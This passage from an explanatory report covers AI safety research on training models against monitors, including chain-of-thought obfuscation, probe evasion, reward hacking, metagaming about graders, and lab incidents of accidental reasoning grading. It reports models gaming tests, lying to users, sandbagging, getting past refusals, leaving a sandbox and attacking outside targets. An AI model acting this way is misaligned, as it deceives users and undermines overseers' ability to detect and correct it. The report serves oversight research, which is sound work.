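In this part of the study, the monitor could read the reasoning but not the actions. A monitor that also saw the edited test might have caught the example. The experiment shows that a penalty can make the chain of thought much less useful as evidence, but not that the agent could hide from every kind of monitor. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and use even light pressure with extreme caution.

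### Rewards that never score the reasoning

A developer could follow that advice and reward only the agent's outputs, not its reasoning. Labs have sometimes scored reasoning by accident, but even if they avoid this, training on outputs may change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Drori, Marks and colleagues raised this problem in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025).

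Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the reward for outputs is wrong. They used three models and three tasks, and on each task they trained one copy of the model on a correct reward and another on a flawed one.

| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit |
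| Judging | Preference scores for two responses that people had rated equal | A strong preference for the response from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude |
| Coding | A correct program | A program that passes some tests and fails others |

Neither copy received a reward or penalty for its reasoning. After training on the flawed rewards, the models hacked them in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped little. On the judging task, it detected no more hacks than a weaker one because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

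These models were probably not hiding anything, since they had no penalty to avoid. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model mostly reasons about what its prompt asks, while training separately changes what it writes. The flawed rewards were also cruder than most real ones, since they rewarded the model for doing the opposite of what the prompt asked or implied. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so that it no longer contradicted the reward, the reasoning still revealed little in two of the three models.

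The researchers also tested a remedy. After the first training run, a language model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and wrote several descriptions of what the reward seemed to favour. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward. They then restarted training with this description in half of the prompts, and trained the model to produce the resulting reasoning without it. The monitor now caught 85% of hacks but also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task.

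The models still hacked in 79% of outputs, so the remedy made the misconduct visible but did not remove most of it. The descriptions may be more useful if developers read them directly. For example, a developer who read in one description that high reward goes to responses over the 1,351-word limit could correct the reward.

Developers also need a way to notice when reasoning becomes less informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model rate the reasoning for legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. If a model reasons about a short answer but then gives a long one, its reasoning could score well on legibility but should score poorly on coverage. Emmons and colleagues found high scores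 for the reasoning of several leading models on difficult benchmarks. They warn that their measure does not replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

### Training against a lie detector

Training a model against an activation probe can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the probe, even though the probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that the outcome depends heavily on how developers do the training.

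One experiment used a new dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A lie-detecting probe trained on 5% of the data then helped label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2, on the assumption that a hurried reviewer would prefer the lie.

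Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and with GRPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and is trained towards those that score above the group's average. The table shows three of the resulting models, tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Probe's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
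| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The result at 57% recall is strong evidence for the second premise. If the probe missed lies at random, a lie would earn 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 on average, much less than the 1 earned by telling the truth. The model lied anyway, because it learned to write the kinds of lie the probe missed. Average recall can therefore badly overstate how well a penalty deters an agent that can choose how to misbehave.

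GRPO reinforces the model's own attempts that score well, so later attempts can build on them. DPO trains on one fixed pair for each question, which makes it less likely that the model will learn to fool the probe. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. This is encouraging for teams that build preference pairs from selected trajectories, but less so for those that keep collecting new pairs from the latest model, because repeated rounds bring back some of the exploration that GRPO allows.

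A penalty for moving away from the original model also affected how often the trained model lied. When the probe's recall was about 70%, strengthening this penalty reduced lying under GRPO towards zero, while weakening it led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. At about 90% recall, the penalty made much less difference. The original model was already fairly honest, so staying close to it helped keep the trained model honest. The same penalty might preserve bad behaviour in a model that started with it.

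Wehner and Fritz (2025) also got a good result with DPO in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had a small model, Gemma-3-1B, write five replies to each toxic comment, then used a probe to choose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Held-out probes still detected toxicity well, with an AUROC of 0.938. When a text classifier chose the pairs instead, 11% of replies were toxic and the held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.866.

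This suggests that training on a probe does not always ruin probes as detectors, but the evidence is weak. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the improvement is a difference of nine replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike the deception that developers most want probes to find.

### Which monitors survive training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what keeps a monitor effective when a model is trained against it, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, in three environments that each had a loophole. In the main environment, the model could pass a coding task by replacing the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order, and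 they could check for certain whether each answer was a hack.

Most runs still ended in hacking when training penalised answers flagged by a probe or a language model judge. Simulated monitors that made errors at random, with 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards help to explain why. A successful hack earned 3.5 points and each flag subtracted 3, so with a monitor that caught 90% of hacks at random, hacking earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran, plus 3 if it solved the problem, which happened about 35% of the time. After subtracting 0.3 for false alarms, honest attempts averaged about 1.25, more than hacking. With the same false alarms, hacking would earn more if the monitor caught fewer than 75% of hacks. A model can learn the patterns in a real monitor's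 errors and get caught less often, which it can't do when the errors are random.

The judges' errors had such a pattern. Hacks became more likely to come with explanations that made the code look legitimate, and the judge was less accurate on such answers. When trained against a probe, the model first settled on hacks the probe already tended to miss. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the text through both the trained and the original model. Cundy and Gleave applied their probe only to the original model's activity, so their experiment could not have produced evasion through changes in the trained model's activity.

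Training against a monitor can also improve a model's behaviour while making the monitor less reliable. One probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe detects. An audit of behaviour alone would not show that the probe had become less reliable.

Training against one judge also made held-out judges less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three held-out judges fell by 30% to 34%. In the earlier example, if the held-out monitor's recall fell from 80% to 35%, it would flag 1.75% of runs. A developer who still assumed 80% recall would estimate misconduct at 2.2% when it was really 5%. All the judges used the same prompt, which may explain part of their shared weakness. A held-out monitor is probably safer if it uses different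 evidence, such as a direct check of whether a test file changed, but people should still audit a sample.

Several choices reduced hacking or evasion:

- **More capable judges.** Four judges performed similarly before training, but the stronger ones generally lost less accuracy during it. Asking a judge to reason first helped one and harmed another.
- **Higher recall.** Flagging more answers suppressed hacking better, even at the cost of more false alarms.
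- **Moderate penalties.** Weak penalties failed to stop hacking, while strong ones encouraged evasion. With the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.
- **Discarding flagged answers.** With probes, leaving flagged answers out of training prevented the shift in internal activity. The model still learned hacks that the probe missed, and judges gained nothing from this method.
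- **Easier problems.** Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, where honest attempts succeeded more often.

Discarding trajectories can let a model avoid penalties, as Cursor found when Composer did so by making invalid tool calls. A monitor used for training can also favour recall more than one that feeds a review queue, because its false alarms only penalise some good answers, which a model can often tolerate.

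Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Improved monitors of both kinds reduced this agreement to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. When the model wrote biographies, an improved judge stopped it from inventing facts to add detail, but an improved probe helped only slightly. The probe caught 68% of invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. Accuracy measured before the model's training was therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor would work.

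### Users who reward being misled

A user's approval has the same weakness as a monitor's verdict, because the user can only judge what she notices. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users about five months before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. They collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained the model on those ratings with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version.

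The model had behaved acceptably in nearly all cases before training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one scenario, it tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error, and they tended to rate the model badly if it admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. The refund agent could learn to mislead customers in the same way if the shop trained it on their thanks, because a customer who hears that her refund is on its way has no reason to complain yet.

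The researchers then varied the share of users who would reward harmful replies. In a scenario where users discussed personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. If every conversation with susceptible users went wrong, a random sample of 100 conversations would still contain none of these conversations about 13% of the time, and average quality would hardly change. To detect this, a developer would need to compare groups of users or deliberately sample people who seem vulnerable.

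Two common remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data made the model do better in safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation, presumably because the filter let it through.

These users were simulated, and their background notes hinted at who was easily persuaded. Real users give less obvious clues, though a product that remembers past conversations may have many such clues. The study shows that such targeting can emerge from ordinary training on ratings, but it does not estimate how many real users would reward it.

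### Agents that reason about the grader

In the example at the start of the section, an agent either behaves better or hides its misconduct. It could also behave well only where it expects to be graded. Audits and held-out monitors might then find nothing wrong, because the conduct they examine really is good.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The second learned the reverse. If the first copy then used that style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap would show how strongly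 the model favours the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied this test to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. Honesty followed a similar pattern. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The model's beliefs about what graders reward had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the later version than in the early one.

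To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding style, the gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. This supports the measure, but the main findings concern unfinished versions of one model with artificially taught beliefs, so they do not show how a released agent would behave.

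OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the same stretch of o3's training by reading its chain of thought. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described, such as whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. It became more common during training, even in a test where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. In alignment evaluations, the share of samples explicitly stating that the scenario might be a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

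Later training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform deliberately, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model in the first test had adopted better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

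Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal Codex traffic and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates are not comparable because they come from different models and use different units. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified its setting as deployment.

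OpenAI's warning about caught misconduct applies to the use of selected trajectories. When developers turn the cases they catch into tests and improve the model on those tests, they may favour models that can tell when someone is watching. Such a model would stop misbehaving in the kinds of run the monitor covers well but might continue elsewhere. Developers should therefore also examine how the agent behaves when it has reason to think nobody is monitoring it.

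### The case for using the flags

These results don't rule out training on what monitors find. If a shop knows that its agent makes false statements about refund dates and doesn't correct it, customers will keep losing money. Wong and colleagues saw hacking in every unmonitored run on their standard coding problems, which shows that inaction has a downside too. Baker and colleagues' penalised agent did cheat less, although it still cheated in hidden ways.

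The case for such training is strongest for faults that a program can check without interpreting the agent's words. The shop can compare every refusal with the purchase date in its order table, which the agent cannot change by writing a more persuasive explanation. *RLVP* (2026) recommends combining verifiable penalties like this with a reward for completing the task and credit for doing the right thing instead. In its experiments, penalties without a reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing useful.

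*MiRL* (2026) takes a similar approach with agents that work in a command-line terminal. The agent earns a reward only if its work passes the tests and it avoids a particular misbehaviour. Unlike with a small deduction, the agent cannot make up for detected misconduct by doing well on the task. Undetected misconduct still earns the full reward, so the rule depends on how well the check detects it. A penalty may also have to cover each fault explicitly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an unwanted habit kept spreading through a model's replies until a penalty specifically covered it.

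Developers could instead reward openness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward that is highest when something inserted in the prompt has influenced the model's answer and the model cites it as a reason in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, by contrast, the agent received less reward when it admitted a plan to cheat. But a model might learn to mention such influences whether or not they affected its answer, so the developer would still need to test whether the admissions are true.

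An experiment comparing three copies of the same agent could settle more of the dispute. Using one set of flagged runs, the developer would train the first copy on the flags, use the flags only to repair the tasks and tools for the second, and leave the third unchanged. Auditors who did not know which copy produced each run would then review random runs from all three, including runs where the agent had reason to believe it was unmonitored.

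The case for training on flags would be much stronger if the first copy's true misconduct fell as much as its flag rate, the probes and held-out monitors kept their recall, and the result held across several runs with large agents on long tasks. If auditors found that flags had fallen much more than misconduct, or that the agent behaved worse when it expected no monitoring, developers would have good reason to keep monitors' verdicts out of training. If repairing the tasks and tools worked as well as training on flags, developers could make those repairs and avoid the risk of training on verdicts.

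## How labs separate monitoring from training, and where they failed

In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another language model) scores each attempt, and the scores feed into the reward. Training with a grader that reads the chain of thought can teach a model to leave its plans to cheat out of that reasoning, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI therefore aims to keep the chain of thought from its graders. Graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have received it anyway, mostly because of technical errors in training runs. Monitoring also changes models without a grader, and the best-documented case comes from OpenAI's internal use.

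### What the rule covers

In March 2026, Korbak and Carroll wrote that OpenAI remained committed to putting no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September are more concrete, recommending that automated graders be unable to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

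They also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit a test environment. OpenAI thus allows training against misconduct that shows in a model's actions. In the refund example, a grader could lower the reward because the order table shows that the refund was valid, but it should not penalise the agent for writing in its reasoning that it would guess the purchase date.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may preserve information that the model's outputs are rewarded for not displaying, such as an intent to misbehave. For this to work, a developer also has to keep anything derived from the reasoning out of the reward. If a monitor read the chain of thought and passed the grader a single number, training would still put pressure on the reasoning, even though the grader never saw it.

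Anthropic has given this kind of separation less priority. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on the chain of thought being informative, so a lapse does less to weaken the company's case for safety.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. It discovered this after building a system to detect such exposure automatically and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI had released that model in March, when it restated its commitment.

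OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared the graders' rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured effect.
- It tracked a general monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with the same result, but did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran experiments on how much grading of the reasoning it takes to change various properties of that reasoning. All but one exposed more samples than the training of any released model had, and the amounts tested were not enough to change the properties studied.

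Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence and largely agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The tests would have revealed a large effect but could easily have missed a change in something the model rarely writes.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader had penalized only those. Those trajectories would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently from a multiplication error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the general score would not change.

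Whether so little pressure matters depends on the size of the training run. Redwood's rough rule is that if the reasoning's effect on the reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the reward, then training on N trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories whose reward depends only on the reasoning. Ten million affected trajectories would then be equivalent to 1,000 such trajectories. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot calculate this with real figures. Redwood suspected that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's reinforcement learning could exceed the training used in most published experiments on the subject.

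The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even then, monitors would probably catch harmful actions, because the model would still reason about them. But OpenAI could learn less about the model's goals, and later models trained partly on its outputs might also learn not to mention such things.

Redwood saw an early draft and could not evaluate some of its key claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer found the post reasonable, assuming the unpublished evidence supports it, but thought it would still not convince a reader who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

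### Anthropic's repeated lapses

Redwood had criticised Anthropic earlier over three separate exposures. The table adds OpenAI's for comparison.

| Models affected | Share of training exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | — | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
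| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | Another technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Grader had access to the reasoning |

The 8% error went unnoticed through the training of three models. Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Redwood suspected that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it acknowledged that this was speculation.

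Redwood suggested that someone could have read a random sample of 100 of the graders' exact inputs. With 8% of episodes exposed, this check would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. It would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood therefore proposed an automated test as well, in which the developer changes only the chain of thought in a recorded run and scores the run again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's ordinary randomness would explain, the chain of thought is somehow affecting the reward. The test would also detect a monitor that passes its verdict to the grader as a number.

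Redwood estimates that noticing the problem should have taken one person a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. Outsiders may underestimate how much work this takes in a large company, but even several times that effort would cost little compared with training another model.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, and noted how openly the models described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI made its own disclosure later. Outside readers therefore cannot assume that no grader has seen a model's reasoning just because it is candid.

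Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he did not think the accidents were the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the output, which graders are supposed to score, and do not sharply distinguish reasoning from output. Training on the output may therefore also shape the reasoning, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's experiments.

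### How findings reach the model without a grader

Staff act on what monitors find, so monitoring can change a model even if its verdicts never enter the reward.

| Route | Example | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an environment | Staff fix a bug that let an agent pass without doing the task | The agent keeps the tendency and finds another bug |
| Adding tests | An incident becomes a test for later versions | Later versions recognise tests of that kind |
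| Choosing between versions | The developer releases the version with fewer flags | That version's misconduct is harder to detect |
| Training a related skill | The model practises remembering instructions | Forgetting was not the cause |

Repairing an environment carries the least risk of teaching a model to conceal cheating, because it removes the reward for cheating without penalizing the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this during Baker and colleagues' experiment.

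Using monitor flags to choose between model versions is riskier. Suppose version A misbehaves in 2% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, while version B misbehaves in 3% and the monitor catches half. The monitor flags 1.8% of A's runs and 1.5% of B's, so a developer who relies on the flags picks the worse model. The pressure toward evasion is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because choosing can only favour evasion that a version already has, whereas training can build it up over many attempts. Evasion can still accumulate if each generation of models starts from the version that looked best in the last.

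OpenAI used test results this way in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty about its actions and on asking permission before going beyond a task, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The decision was sound, since the alternative was to release a model it knew was less honest. But when the next version does better on those tests, OpenAI will need other evidence that the model has improved outside them.

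### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the fullest account of these routes. It describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored what the model did.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal evaluation, it had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack. But the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, so the model left its sandbox and did that. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

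None of OpenAI's existing evaluations had captured such behaviour. The company paused internal access and made four changes:

1. It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions, because it had found that its models did this less well during long runs.
3. It added a monitor that considers the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user then examines the alert and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.
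4. It made long sessions, and the monitor's interventions in them, easier for users to inspect.

The third change is meant to catch harmful sequences of steps that controls on single actions would let through. OpenAI explicitly describes only the second change as training. That training did not need a monitor's verdict as a reward, because a developer can check directly whether a model still follows an instruction from many hours earlier.

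OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. The replay was limited because the model did not always repeat its original behaviour and OpenAI could not reconstruct each environment perfectly.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and little harm followed only because the command happened to time out. If a developer wants to know what a model is inclined to do, it should rate the model's attempts as well as their results.

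OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often. The account appeared on the day staff linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents.

### Did the repairs reach the cause?

OpenAI reported that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in deployment. If that holds generally, developers can learn from monitoring without rewarding a model for satisfying the monitor. But OpenAI published no rates, and it changed the model, the monitor and the users' controls at about the same time. A monitor that pauses sessions could reduce incidents even if the model itself had not become safer.

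The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argued that the repairs did not fix the main problem, which is that the model puts its goal ahead of its instructions. In the newsletter's view, a developer that fixes each symptom will face the same problem again in a more capable model. If this happens often, the developer may have to start the training run over, or risk teaching the model to hide its misalignment.

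OpenAI's examples partly support this objection. The GitHub submission could have come from forgetting or from confusing two sets of instructions. In another case, though, the model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was working around a block, so it had plainly not forgotten the block. OpenAI could test whether forgetting is the cause by reminding the model of a rule just before it has to decide. If violations became rare, memory would be a large part of the problem, and if they continued, better memory would not fix it.

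Tests that a developer writes after training ends give better evidence, because the training cannot have targeted them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two such tests, both set in simulated workplaces. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a refusal from Auto-Review, the model that checks an agent's commands, in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second, the agent faced a warning from the software it was using, and Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

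OpenAI based another test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but had not built training environments to match this test. The result is therefore some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation, which patching would not achieve.

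Outside evaluators were more cautious. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking evaluations that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

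These figures suggest that Astra follows explicit limits much better than implied ones. That is progress on the failures seen in July, but Astra can still put its goal ahead of a limit that the instructions don't state. GPT-6.1 Astra's poorer results on honesty and permission also show that an improvement in one version may be lost in the next.

### Why GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Until 2026, OpenAI's results on monitorability were fairly reassuring, since reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce it meaningfully. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning, and OpenAI says that's a good sign* reported that, in a March study, reasoning models almost always failed to control their chain of thought when told to.

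Astra's results in September were much worse. In OpenAI's evaluations, a second model monitored Astra by answering questions about what it had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. For example, a monitor that identifies 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

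| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In a few tests, the gap remained even when both models wrote equally long reasoning. For example, a hint would shift Astra's answers, but its chain of thought would give a reason that seemed unrelated to the hint.

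Astra also had far more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing it in alternating upper and lower case. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this in only 1.7% of attempts and Sol in 16.1%, while Astra did so in 60.9%. Astra's control grew markedly during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject, so tasks that require written reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

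However, fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Astra could do much more without it than earlier models could. Results from the AI Security Institute suggested that the length of tasks Astra could complete this way had grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that this ability and Astra's control over its reasoning increased together, but it was still investigating the causes.

OpenAI was fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought was responsible for Astra's greater control, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not explain it. The word "significant" matters because the GPT-5.4 case showed how difficult it is to rule out an effect from a small exposure.

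Some outside experts doubted that the architecture was harmless. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same block of the network several times before producing any text. This saves computing power, but the intermediate steps never appear in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

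Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard on monitorability. OpenAI could strengthen its claim by publishing a comparison of similar models trained with and without loops.

If OpenAI is right about the causes, Astra became harder to monitor while the separation rule was working more or less as intended. The rule removes one incentive to hide incriminating thoughts, but it gives a model no reason to write its thoughts down. Suppose the refund agent got an empty result and refused the refund without writing any reasoning. A monitor could see that the refusal was wrong, but not whether the agent had misread the result or knowingly made up the date.

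The rule also cannot stop a model from learning uninformative reasoning from an older model's outputs, or from carrying habits from its own graded answers into its reasoning. Redwood Research thought either problem might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warned companies and campaigners against focusing too much on that mistake.

OpenAI was investigating whether it could reverse the change in later models. It was also studying alternatives, such as probes of internal activity and training models to confess. It said it would need new ways to show that a model is aligned before accepting a further decline beyond some limit. By November, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which could reveal a decline early enough to change the training run.

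Apollo Research will examine the question from inside OpenAI, under an agreement OpenAI signed on 16 November. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work there for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.
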